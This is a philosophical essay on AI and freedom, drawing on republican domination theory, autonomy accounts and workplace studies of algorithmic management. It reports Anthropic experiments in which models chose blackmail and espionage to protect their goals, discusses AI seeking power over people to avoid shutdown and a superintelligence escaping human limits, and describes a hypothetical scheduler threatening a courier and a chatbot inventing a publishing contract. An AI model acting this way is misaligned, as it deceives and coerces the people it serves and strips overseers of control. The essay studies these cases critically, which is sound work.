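In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported experiments in which models resorted to blackmail. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a version of this account in its study materials. The experimenters gave models considerable autonomy and put obstacles in the way of their goals. In the blackmail scenario, the model could try to prevent an impending event. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to engage in the kinds of harmful behaviour that companies fear from disloyal employees, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such cases in real deployments.

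According to the account, the models "independently and intentionally" chose harmful actions through "deliberate strategic reasoning", not out of confusion or error. If a model sets out its situation, considers what blackmail would achieve and then sends the message, it meets Carroll and colleagues' condition for intent almost by definition, and its behaviour can be predicted from the intentional stance. This is stronger evidence of intent than the Friday message, which a program could send without a plan by repeating whatever worked before.

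One objection is that the scenarios were contrived, because few office assistants will ever face an imminent threat and have a way to blackmail someone. This is clearly a good reason not to use the scenarios to estimate how often deployed systems blackmail people, but it doesn't show that the behaviour was unintentional. A person who attempts blackmail in a sting operation still does so intentionally, even though the situation was staged.

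The objection is stronger when combined with the objection about imitation. The more a scenario resembles a thriller, the easier it is to explain the blackmail as the system continuing a familiar kind of story. The system's written reasoning doesn't settle whether that explanation is right, because characters in thrillers also explain their plans.

Changing the scenario would be more informative than making it more realistic. Experimenters could keep the secret and the imminent event but tell the model that the person it could blackmail has no power to stop the event. A model continuing a thriller might well send the threat anyway, because a threat would still fit the story, whereas a model trying to prevent the event should look for someone who can stop it. If the model did look for such a person, a sceptic who thinks it is merely playing a part would have to say that the part includes choosing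 victims by whether threatening them would work. Choosing victims this way would come very close to the kind of intention that Hayek and Day require before they call someone unfree.

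## Whether an AI system can dominate people

Suppose the scheduling agent in version 3 never sends its threat, and the courier works the shifts he likes for a year. The agent could have sent the threat at any time, and nobody at the company was checking. The courier has lost no options, and there is no obstacle whose source we could look for. Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic and not any party, think he may still have been unfree all year.

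### Unused power

The Romans used the word *dominatio* for a master's power over a slave. A slave with an easy-going master might do as he liked most days, but only with his master's permission, and so he still had no liberty. In Pettit's modern example, an employer can fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government. At election time he lets her say what she wants, and she does. He hasn't interfered with her, but she depends on his continuing to allow it, so in Pettit's terms she has latitude but not liberty.

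In republican political theory, an agent dominates a choice if it has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Republicans traditionally call such power arbitrary. Pettit stresses that "arbitrary" means "unchecked", regardless of how well the power is used, so even a sensible employer can have arbitrary power.

Many dominated choices hardly matter. For Pettit, the serious complaint is the domination of a person, which happens when that person lacks adequate protection in the "basic liberties", the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as speaking, moving house, making contracts and managing one's own affairs. Protection is adequate if people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on anyone's power to interfere. Pettit calls this the eyeball test. Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, a timid person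 may still be free. Someone whose employer could have sacked her at any moment was unfree, even if she learned this only years later.

### What a dominator has to be

In Pettit's account, a dominator must meet three conditions:

- it is an agent, either individual or collective;
- it can interfere in someone's choice more or less at will;
- it is aware that it can.

The courier has no such complaint against the weather, because the weather is not an agent. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. Some agents make plans for whatever comes up, as a local council does when it handles public dangers. Others only follow ready-made plans, like the life-savers the council hires, who have one plan for swimmers with cramp and another for those caught in a rip current. Even the life-savers would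 dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

An AI system therefore wouldn't have to be very flexible to dominate someone. The scheduler in version 3 probably qualifies as an agent, but the software in versions 1 and 2 doesn't, because its suspensions serve no goal of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports a stricter standard from Frank Lovett, another republican, who requires a general ability to act intentionally on beliefs and desires. Whether the scheduler meets that standard is as disputed as whether it has intentions.

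Whether the scheduler can interfere at will depends on what the company has connected it to and who monitors it. It can't if a manager approves every message, but if its messages go out unread, it can mislead a courier about his options whenever that would help to fill a shift. Even if a program has no will that could turn against anyone, the scheduler in version 3 would threaten the courier if its goal came to require that.

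The awareness condition has stranger results. Pettit requires awareness because someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere isn't yet able to use them. Suppose the company's engineers accidentally give the scheduler permission to close accounts, without mentioning it in the scheduler's instructions. If the scheduler lists its permissions one night while the courier is asleep and finds the new one, then on Pettit's account it gains power over him at that moment. Pettit accepts a similar result for groups of people who haven't noticed what they could do together. He calls their domination of others a likely possibility but not yet a fact. It is also debatable whether a program that lists its own tools is aware of them. The program is aware if awareness means having a representation that can guide action, but not if it means conscious knowledge.

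The company meets the conditions more easily. It is a collective agent that can suspend any courier, and its managers know this. They don't need to know about the lost-signal criterion in version 2, because the conditions require them to be aware of the power, not of the grounds for each suspension.

### A kind master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of a future in which computers had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond ours in almost every field, hope to make it friendly, so that it goes on caring about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this wouldn't save our freedom, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in numbered premises.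 Slightly condensed, they are:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A superintelligent AI would have that capacity even if it were friendly.
5. Therefore, we should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

Few people would deny that we should want to be free, and the next two premises follow from Pettit's theory of freedom. Sparrow mainly has to show that a friendly superintelligence would still have the capacity to interfere. For this he borrows an assumption from the people he is criticising, who generally believe that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit it and want it to be friendly for that reason.

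Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would dominate people even if it asked them what they wanted and then carried it out, as an executive carries out the decisions of a legislature. A government that listens to its citizens leaves them free only if they can stop it when it fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would consult people only for as long as it chose to. Sparrow expects people would pander to it, much as dogs work to please whoever feeds them.

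Without denying that such an AI would dominate us, Luck finds that the argument applies equally well to God. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God may never intervene in the world, but could do so at any time. We couldn't overthrow this God or face it as an equal. So anyone convinced by Sparrow's argument should also hope that God doesn't exist.

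Luck thinks people who would like God to exist can avoid this conclusion by revising the first premise. He suggests that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. He supports this with two imaginary futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity transform itself, and people become decadent and fearful and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. If the AI can't act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. If it can, it stops us, which is clearly better. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy.

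The comparison with God won't trouble someone who is content for God not to exist. It also supports the case for AI less than it seems to, because under Luck's revised premise, a dominator is acceptable only if it would interfere when, and only when, doing so was right. Swinburne's God meets that condition by definition, but engineers would have to build an AI that met it, and Luck isn't confident that they could.

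The alien story shows that we might want something to have the power to stop us, but it is less clear that this power should be unchecked. Courts and police stop people from doing terrible things and still answer to others. To justify unchecked power, Luck therefore needs a case in which everyone who could check it has become corrupt, and his story provides one. Sparrow could grant this and still see no reason to accept a master before such a thing has happened. He allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks we should regard the prospect as a threat.

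### Whether training could be a check

A developer might promise to train its AI never to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a strict view from Pettit's 2012 book, on which domination persists unless an external check removes the option of interfering, replaces it with another or keeps the agent from considering it. An internal obstacle can reduce domination only if it disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. On this view, an employer who has resolved never to fire anyone over politics still dominates his staff, though one with a phobia so severe that he can't dismiss anybody may not.

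The company in version 3 could place an external check on the scheduler, either by disconnecting the messaging tool so that the scheduler could not threaten anyone, or by having a person read each message before it goes out. The company could instead reward polite messages and penalise threats in training. The scheduler would then still have the tool but be less likely to use it for threats, which seems closer to the employer's resolution than to his phobia.

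Training might conceivably make a model unable to threaten people, whatever instruction, argument or staff shortage it encountered. That would be hard to establish, because good behaviour in ordinary cases doesn't show that a model has lost the ability to behave badly. The models that Williams and Carroll trained behaved well with most simulated users but manipulated the few who were vulnerable.

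For the courier, it also matters who can undo the training. Training is an outside constraint on the model, but for the company it is self-restraint, which the company can reverse. Lovett denies that self-regulation by the powerful even reduces domination. Training would count as a check on the company only if an outside body required it and could find out whether the company had complied.

Sparrow accepts that we could remain free alongside an AI that couldn't act against our interests because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he worries that its fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from ours. He also questions whether something with hardwired desires would be an agent at all. Luck makes the good reply that most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, yet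 are still agents.

This example is also awkward for Pettit, because it is strange that a phobia can stop an employer from dominating staff if equally firm decency can't. A republican could answer that decency responds to reasons, so a clever argument or a bad year might weaken it. But then a model could avoid dominating people only if it didn't respond even to good reasons for interfering. An email agent that could never lock its user out of her account couldn't hold the account to ransom, but it also couldn't lock the account to keep a stranger from logging in.

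Training can be worthwhile even if it isn't a check on an AI system's power. Pettit distinguishes the worry that someone may well use a power from the worry that they have it at all. Training makes a system less likely to use its power, but the power remains until someone else can stop the system from using it.

### Power over people and power to do things

Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence would have power over us. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks how AI systems might get such power. He distinguishes power over people, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things, which an agent can get from money or technology.

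Power to do things is useful for almost any goal, and one party can gain it without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while everyone else becomes healthier. This undermines the argument that humans will lose out because AI systems will probably seek power and one party's gain in power is always another's loss. Bales thinks that someone necessarily loses when another party gains illegitimate power over them, which he calls domination. Legitimate power over people need not involve such a loss. His example is an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit.

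AI systems might nevertheless want power over people, either to use their labour or to keep them from switching the systems off. Bales notes that these motives apply only to systems in a middle range of ability. Weaker systems couldn't control people, and much stronger ones would have little use for human labour and little to fear from people. Even in the middle range, an AI might do better by paying people than by forcing them, just as countries often trade instead of going to war.

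These doubts concern whether AI systems would actively dominate us. Sparrow's argument depends only on whether they could, and Bales finds it plausible that they could once they controlled crucial military and economic systems. He mentions one possible exception, in which some AI systems care about people and set up institutions that restrain the rest. Sparrow could reply that we would then depend on the goodwill of the AI systems that restrain the others, unless we had some control over those institutions.

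### The people who hold the power

With present-day software, we can look for the dominator among the people who build and run it. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title term for automated systems used to exercise power over us by largely determining what we may know, what we may have and what our options will be. He treats power as something that agents hold. If the people who design or deploy a system have effective control of it, they hold the power and the system is their tool. In version 1, then, the courier is subject to the managers who use the software.

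Automation can also give managers more power. Lazar mentions a car lease under which software disables the car as soon as the driver misses a payment. The penalty is no more severe, but it deters the driver more because it is more certain. Suppose a delivery company charges couriers £20 for declining an order. Declining costs a courier £2 on average if a dispatcher notices one refusal in ten, but £20 if software detects every refusal.

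Lazar measures power by its degree (how much the holder can affect someone), its scope (how much of that person's life it covers) and its concentration (how many people one holder has power over). He thinks automation increases all three. One of his examples is Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict reoffending. The company's chief executive could influence thousands of cases in several jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

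However, Lazar thinks some AI systems are more than tools. If a system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control effectively, the system itself may exercise power. He considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases. They don't have to be conscious or moral agents to exercise power. Roughly, a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise and isn't under another agent's effective control.

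The company and its scheduler could both have the power, although the last requirement suggests that only one of them does. A factory owner may be able to sack his foreman, but the foreman can still bully the workers between the owner's visits, so the workers are subject to both. Likewise, the company's ability to switch off its scheduler protects the courier only if something makes the company use that ability on his behalf. The supplier may also have some power over the courier if it can update the model remotely, but it has no continuing power if it sold a finished model that it can't change.

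Some republicans would distinguish between the rules in versions 1 and 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lovett's early view that power isn't arbitrary if it is constrained by reliably enforced rules that everyone concerned knows. By that standard, a published rating cut-off that software applies to everyone might dominate couriers less than a moody dispatcher does. Lovett even accepted that if apartheid had strictly followed explicit rules, it might have stopped dominating people while still oppressing them. One objection is that the people under such rules have no say in them. The cut-off also does little to constrain a company that can change it tomorrow. The lost-signal rule fails even Lovett's test, because nobody knows it exists.

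### Structures as dominators

Some workers might seem to have a master that is not a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Yanis Varoufakis's description of warehouse and delivery workers managed by algorithms. The algorithms set workloads and generate efficiency standards, and they cut the hours of workers who miss those standards or dismiss them. The workers typically have no way to contest these decisions.

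The idea that a system can dominate people without a particular dominator is older than computers. Nineteenth-century American labour republicans, whose ideas Alex Gourevitch has studied, complained that people without land or tools had to find themselves a master. Suppose a courier is unemployed and every company that might hire him manages its workers by algorithm. None of them has power over him yet, because he hasn't signed a contract. But he can't afford to refuse them all, so he already seems to be unfree.

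Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan locate domination in the laws, norms and customs that give people unequal standing. Gädeke allows that individuals can also dominate, but only where such laws, norms and customs are in place, while Hasan denies that individuals as such ever do. A man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaveholder could kill his victim, but it would be strange to call him the dominator when law and custom still treat him as property. If Gädeke is right, whether workers are dominated under an algorithmic boss depends on whether society authorises companies to treat them as people with no standing to object, not on whether the algorithm is an agent.

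Republicans such as Pettit and Lovett reply that structures only make it possible for agents to dominate, a position Hasan calls the facilitation view. This view is convincing in the warehouse case, because somebody there can rewrite the algorithm's targets and give workers a way to appeal. Calling the algorithm the boss draws attention away from that person.

The reply works less well for the unemployed courier. Pettit could say that the courier has a complaint against the state even if nobody is to blame for his situation, because the state could fix it. Pettit supports welfare laws partly so that others can't use people's need to make them accept contracts under which they are likely to be dominated. In practice this gives structural theorists much of what they want. They would still insist that the courier is unfree now, whereas a republican who looks for a particular dominator may have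 to say that he will soon be unfree.

For Pettit, a group without a formal organisation can dominate someone only if its members know they can rely on one another. He gives the example of a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the others would back him if he told a newcomer to leave. The ten employers who share a screening model have no such understanding if they merely bought the same software, though they would if they had agreed to honour one another's rejections. The vendor doesn't need anyone's cooperation, so it has a dominating power over applicants if it knows it can change the model to exclude whomever it likes and nothing stops it.

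### Whether a machine could be a superior

Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint is about subordination, a relation in which one person is inferior to another. As Pettit reports his view, only natural persons can be superior or inferior in this sense, and it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. The people involved must also register the inequality, such as when the stronger person uses or welcomes the advantage, or the weaker feels fear or gratitude. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted that power, he would still dominate her, but on Kolodny's account he wouldn't subordinate her.

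It follows that an AI system can't subordinate anyone, however powerful it is. A state can't either, but Kolodny points out that citizens may be inferior to the people behind its "robes and badges". Similarly, the courier may be subordinate to the managers who control the scheduler. Kolodny thinks such relations are less objectionable if they are brief, limited to one part of life or easy to escape. A student who rides for three apps on Saturdays therefore has a weaker complaint than a man who depends on one app.

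If no one controlled a superintelligence, there would be no person behind its orders. Kolodny accepts that subjection to an "alien power" may be objectionable, but finds inferiority the more obvious complaint. He would have to say that the human pets Sparrow imagines, who pander to a machine they can't look in the eye, are not its inferiors, which is hard to believe. An institution may be the wrong sort of thing to compare with a person, but the same isn't obviously true of a single system that has a name, gives orders and receives thanks for its favours. Kolodny suggests that our distaste for subordination descends from the pecking orders of social animals, so a defender of his view could say that it properly applies only among human beings, and that we misdirect it when we feel it towards a machine.

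### Domination everywhere

Pettit counts deception as interference, and anything that talks can deceive. If an unused ability to interfere is enough for domination, then every chatbot dominates its users. A persuasive friend would also dominate a gullible man he could talk out of his savings, and a gentle giant would dominate most people he meets because he could overpower them. Saying that an AI system dominates people would then no longer be a serious criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination".

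Marilyn Friedman discusses a simple solution, which is to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. The giant would then not dominate anyone, but neither would the scheduler in its silent year, even if couriers had accepted every order that year for fear of what it might do. Victoria Costa similarly points out that, on this narrower definition, nobody dominates women who escape men's interference by ingratiating themselves with men or avoiding them.

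On Pettit's definition, an agent can dominate you without using its power to interfere, but the mere possibility that such an agent might appear isn't domination. A language model with no connection to the courier might run his delivery app one day. He should worry about this in proportion to how likely it is, but the model doesn't dominate him now. The same is true of a crowd of strangers who could overpower him together but have no reason to expect one another's support.

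The giant already has the ability, but the law and his neighbours' disapproval give people good reason not to fear him. Pettit doesn't require complete protection, and he thinks trivial penalties may need none at all. Lovett adds in his early work that someone who can easily leave a relationship probably doesn't depend on it enough to be dominated. A chatbot that recommends dull films therefore doesn't dominate a user who can close the window. If she comes to rely on it to deal with her bank, landlord and doctor, more of her basic liberties depend on it and leaving becomes harder.

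None of these limits helps the company in version 3. The courier's livelihood depends on its app, and no one reads the scheduler's messages before they go out. He would have less to fear if he could appeal a suspension to someone outside the company with the authority to reverse it. Umair Ayyub had that option when he went to Australia's Fair Work Commission, but it issued its decision about nine months after Uber Eats removed him.

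## What the constrained person loses and still answers for

A courier who wins his appeal gets his account back, but by then he may have lost more than shifts. In version 3 he lost no options, yet he spent his Friday evening on his bicycle because of a lie. Many philosophers would say he lost some autonomy, which means governing his life by his own values and reasons. They disagree about what autonomy requires, and so about in which versions the courier loses it.

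### What autonomy requires

A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. On Harry Frankfurt's view, the smoker's will is his own only when he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, use this idea to explain a weakness of recommender systems, which typically learn from clicks. Such a system can learn from a gaming addict's clicks that he wants another game, but not that he is trying to quit, so it keeps recommending new ones.

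Gerald Dworkin held a similar view but added a condition about how people come to endorse their motives. Suppose that after a year of Friday messages about his disappointed colleagues, the courier is proud of never letting the team down. He wants to ride on Fridays, and he is glad that he wants to. Frankfurt would find nothing missing, because he thought it didn't matter how someone came to identify with a desire. Dworkin would ask whether the courier formed this attitude through his own reflection or through manipulation. He called this condition procedural independence.

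Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous life requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. In one of his examples, a man trapped in a pit has enough food and can decide whether to sleep now or later, but his choices are too trivial for his life to be autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren, citing Raz, note that beyond some point further options add nothing to autonomy.

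Relational accounts treat a person's standing with other people as part of autonomy. In *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that autonomy requires supportive social circumstances as well as competence and authentic values. They imagine someone raised in an insular religious community whose leaders restrict what its members can learn. As an adult, this person has the means to leave and nobody would stop them, but their upbringing has determined what they can imagine doing. Rubel and colleagues think this person isn't fully free.

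Relational accounts have difficulty explaining people who run their own lives in defiance of everyone around them. A dissident whom her whole town despises may still be highly autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren partly avoid this problem by treating respect from others as only one aspect of autonomy, though they also hold that nobody has full autonomy without it.

### What each courier loses

| | Version 1: rating rule | Version 2: lost signal | Version 3: false warning |
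|---|---|---|---|
| Motives he endorses | Kept | Kept | Kept for Frankfurt, doubtful for Dworkin |
| Mental abilities | Kept | Kept | Kept, but misinformed |
| Adequate options | Depends on his other work | Depends on his other work | Kept |
| Independence from coercion and manipulation | Disputable | Kept | Lost, if a program can coerce or manipulate |
| Standing with others | Depends on whether anyone hears him | Damaged, since nobody can tell him the reason | Damaged |

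The suspensions in versions 1 and 2 remove the same options but affect the courier's independence differently. The rating rule pressures him to please customers, and it could become coercive if losing the account would leave him unable to pay his rent. The lost-signal rule can't pressure him because he doesn't know it exists, but for the same reason he can't plan around it or argue against it. This is why Laitinen and Sahlgren count information as a precondition of autonomy. They cite Rubel and his co-authors' argument that people can rationally endorse or reject a system only if they know how it works.

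In version 3 the courier reasons well from a false belief. He wants to protect his livelihood and is presumably glad to want this, so Frankfurt's view doesn't easily explain what went wrong. Dworkin's early work gives a more plausible result. He suggested that people act freely when they act for reasons they don't mind acting for, and the courier minds working to escape a threat, though he doesn't mind working for money. Raz's independence condition also fits the case well, provided a program can coerce or manipulate.

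### Whether the source changes the loss

The courier could have received the same warning from a human dispatcher, from the scheduling agent, or from a fault that sent an old template to the wrong person. In each case, he would have believed it and taken the shift.

Raz thought that coercion not only limits options but also subjects one person's will to another's, and so expresses disrespect. A fault expresses no disrespect. Even if the scheduler can't express any either, and even in version 3, where the courier lost no options, he lost self-government because he gave up his evening on a false belief about his own situation. This is true whatever the source of the warning. Where there is also disrespect, he has a further complaint.

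Raz also thought that coercion and manipulation have acquired their disrespectful meaning partly by social convention. But the fact that people read threats as disrespectful isn't enough to make the scheduler's message disrespectful, since a printing error that puts an insult on a birthday card doesn't insult anyone. A better reason to find disrespect in version 3 is that the company let an unsupervised program write to couriers about their livelihoods, a choice that can express indifference to them even if the program can't.

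To work out which norms apply to the program itself, Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish two kinds. An "ought-to-do" norm concerns how someone should act, so it applies only to moral agents, who can have duties. An "ought-to-be" norm concerns what something should be like. A heart ought to pump blood and a clock ought to show the time, but neither has a duty to, so neither is to blame if it fails.

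Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that current AI systems aren't moral agents and so can't literally respect or disrespect anyone. But these systems are still subject to norms that don't apply to rivers and stones. Like clocks, they ought to be a certain way, and part of this is that they ought not to be obstacles to human autonomy. To work out what that means in a particular situation, Laitinen and Sahlgren consider what duties a moral agent would have to the people affected, then require the machine to function as if it had those duties. For example, a dispatcher ought not to coerce a courier or treat him as incapable of running his own life, so a scheduling app ought to be such that it doesn't "quasi-coerce" him or "send a message" that he is incapable of this.

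The norms for automated systems don't perfectly match those for people. A human trolley driver doesn't have to sacrifice himself to save others, but an automated trolley presumably has no right to preserve itself. Some norms also require a system to act. A system that does nothing to support autonomy when it should is neglectful in roughly the sense that a clock is slow, in that it falls short of what it ought to be.

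People then have duties to make AI systems what they ought to be. A clockmaker ought to make clocks that work, and a seller ought to warn customers about unreliable ones. Laitinen and Sahlgren similarly divide the duties for AI systems among engineers, salespeople, users, maintenance staff and legislators.

This account explains why the suspension in version 2 is a defect and not just bad luck, without blaming the software. But it may not capture the courier's complaint. If a clock stops and someone misses a train, the clock hasn't wronged him. Rubel and colleagues prefer to discuss algorithmic systems in terms of wrongs rather than harms, and argue that these systems can create circumstances people can't reasonably endorse. The courier seems to be in such a circumstance when he loses his income because of the tower blocks around his home, and it would look the same to him if everyone had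 tested the system carefully. Someone could therefore argue that he is wronged even in that variant.

Anyone who says the courier was wronged should be able to say who wronged him. If the system has no duties, it can't have wronged him, which leaves the company. Laitinen and Sahlgren write that responsible people ought to see to it that AI systems are of the appropriate kind. If this only requires taking care, a careful company has done its duty and nobody has wronged the courier. But if it requires that the system actually be of the appropriate kind, even a careful company has breached its duty when the system isn't, though it has a good excuse.

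Ordinary morality includes duties of both types. A traveller who checks carefully but still takes someone else's identical suitcase has to return it and ought to apologise, though few people would blame him. The stricter duty seems reasonable for a company that uses software to cut off people's income, because the company chose the software and the courier loses income when the software is wrong. If Laitinen and Sahlgren add that duty to their account, they can agree that the company wronged the courier even though the program didn't disrespect him.

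### Restrictions for the person's own good

Suppose the scheduler stops offering the courier late shifts because his braking suggests he is tired. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) applies traditional categories of paternalism to such cases. The paternalism is weak if the courier's main aim is to stay safe and the system interferes only with how he pursues it. It is strong if he would rather earn more at greater risk and the system overrides that aim as mistaken. Paternalism is soft when the system checks that someone understands a choice and is making it voluntarily, and hard when the system restricts them regardless.

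Michael Kühler argued that health apps can exercise neither weak nor strong paternalism, because they can't tell whether a user values health as a means or as a goal. Hofmann replies that AI systems already predict people's preferences in healthcare, travel and other fields, so they could plausibly make this distinction.

Hofmann finds algorithmic paternalism unusual because it apparently has "no pater" and no intentional agent. This may make it less insulting. A manager who cuts the courier's hours for the courier's own good implies that the courier can't judge his own tiredness, while the same cut made by a program may not imply this. But Hofmann points out that without a pater, there is also nobody to ask for reasons or hold accountable. In the courier's case there probably is a pater, since someone at the company decided that the scheduler should monitor tiredness.

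Hofmann uses the term "hard paternalism" rather broadly. One of his examples, which he also uses to illustrate undermined voluntariness, is a town where residents can get public benefits only through an AI scheduling system, so they have to accept conditions they object to. This restricts them, but it is paternalistic only if the conditions are meant for their own good, and not if they merely save the town money.

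Laitinen and Sahlgren say a benevolent restriction must meet at least four conditions to be justified. The person would otherwise face a substantial, preventable harm; the restriction is highly likely to prevent it; the likely benefits outweigh the risks; and no less restrictive method would work. Withholding every late shift would probably fail the last condition if a warning and a paid break would keep the courier just as safe.

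### Options settled before the choice

A person can also lose autonomy before facing a definite choice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months a chatbot praised his work, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and 30 per cent of royalties. It told him where to meet an agent and sign, but no agent came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

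Ji compares the guard with a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree leads to. Nobody deceived the student as the chatbot deceived the guard, but Ji thinks that in both cases AI made a future look attainable while affecting what that future could become.

Ji borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when they face a life-changing decision as their own, aware of the life they are giving up. They convert, in Ji's use of the term, when something coerces them into new values. They drift when they enter a future through inertia or circumstance. An "illusion of opting" arises when an AI system keeps the outward signs of a decision in place while the person is really converting or drifting. For example, a ranked list of careers can contain many options and still make one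 look like the only responsible choice.

This affects what counts as a remedy. Much research on algorithmic decisions is about how to tell people what they could change to get a different result. For the courier, that might be a letter explaining how to get his account back. Ji objects that this approach takes the courier's goal as given and leaves out how delivery work became the future he was trying to secure.

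Parents, teachers and careers advisers have always influenced which futures seem realistic, so Ji needs a way to tell guidance from illusion. Ji's test is whether people can still understand, revise and contest the goals they are pursuing. The test is reasonable, but it makes the poet's case a poor example of anything new, because lying to someone about a contract was already wrong. The student is a better example, though the job market could have changed just as quickly without any AI system giving advice. Ji's theory adds most to Raz's when it concerns the stage at which someone decides what counts as an option.

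### How control feels

People can misjudge how much control they have. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes the sense of agency, the experience of being the author of one's actions, as fallible and sensitive to cues and expectations. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on people's relationships with technology, distinguishes material autonomy, the real authority and ability to decide, from perceived autonomy. It cites users of recommender systems who felt that a "puppet master" was controlling them. Experiments on felt autonomy can therefore show whether people mind who or what controls them, but not how free they are.

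*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four such experiments. In one, 117 people brainstormed ideas for a theme park over a video call. Either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched them and, after three minutes, told them to come up with more ideas. The feed was just an account the researchers had set up, so participants were reacting to the idea of AI surveillance.

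People who thought AI was watching them averaged 3.91 on a seven-point scale of felt autonomy, compared with 4.61 for those with a human watcher. They also produced fewer ideas in a later task, 6.18 on average against 7.74, but the difference in felt autonomy didn't explain this. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people feel more constrained under AI monitoring because they expect an algorithm to misread what they do, whereas they overestimate how well other people understand them.

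In another of the experiments, 814 people imagined working in a call centre.

| Purpose of the monitoring | Algorithm: felt autonomy | Human: felt autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating performance | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Giving feedback to help the worker improve | 3.18 | 3.03 |

When the purpose was to help the worker, the algorithm and the human did not differ significantly. For people under the algorithm, changing the purpose made more difference than replacing the algorithm with a human would have.

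A later study by Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, complicates this picture. In it, 382 players of the computer game Minecraft made an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and they received 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. The AI managers were real this time. One of them, an algorithm that followed rules defined by people, paid an average of 18 cents a round, while human managers paid 29 cents. Players would have earned about 28 cents based on their ratings of their own skill.

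Even so, players under this AI manager didn't rate their treatment as less fair, and they were no less motivated. Under human managers, a rating below a player's own estimate made the treatment seem much less fair, but under the AI manager it made less difference. When humans gave the ratings after seeing the AI's recommendations, players reacted to low ratings as they did under unaided human managers. Dong and colleagues suggest that people may be less inclined to see disrespect in an impersonal system. A harsher AI manager, which paid 11 cents, reduced fairness ratings and motivation. The experiment didn't measure felt autonomy, and it lasted about 40 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how people would react in a job.

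In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) isolated the source of control more cleanly. They paired 244 workers with principals who earned money from the workers' output. In each round, either the principal or an algorithm decided whether the worker had to reach a minimum score to be paid. The algorithm chose at random, though workers didn't know this, and the minimum affected pay in the same way whether the principal or the algorithm imposed it.

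Control by the principal improved workers' performance, but control by the algorithm didn't. However, workers under human control were less likely to entrust the principal with any money in a later game. In an exploratory analysis, they viewed human control more negatively. Schlund and Zitek's results might lead one to expect the opposite.

The type of control may explain the difference. Someone who judges ideas can misunderstand them, so people may prefer a human judge. A minimum score leaves nothing to misunderstand, but a person who chooses to impose it shows distrust. If so, this gives some support to Raz's distinction, because workers seem to react to the attitude behind a restriction as well as the restriction itself.

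Other findings don't settle which reaction is more common. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment in which workers' performance, motivation and sense of fairness didn't differ significantly between AI and human managers. It also describes five studies in which people felt they had lower status under algorithms, including live interactions with a manager based on the language model GPT-3. *A Multi-Layered Perspective on Algorithmic Control Systems* (2025), a study of 329 workers' reactions to hypothetical systems, found that managers' choices about data and about how a system fits into the organisation mattered at least as much as the control mechanisms. Algorithmic control is probably too broad a category to have one typical reaction.

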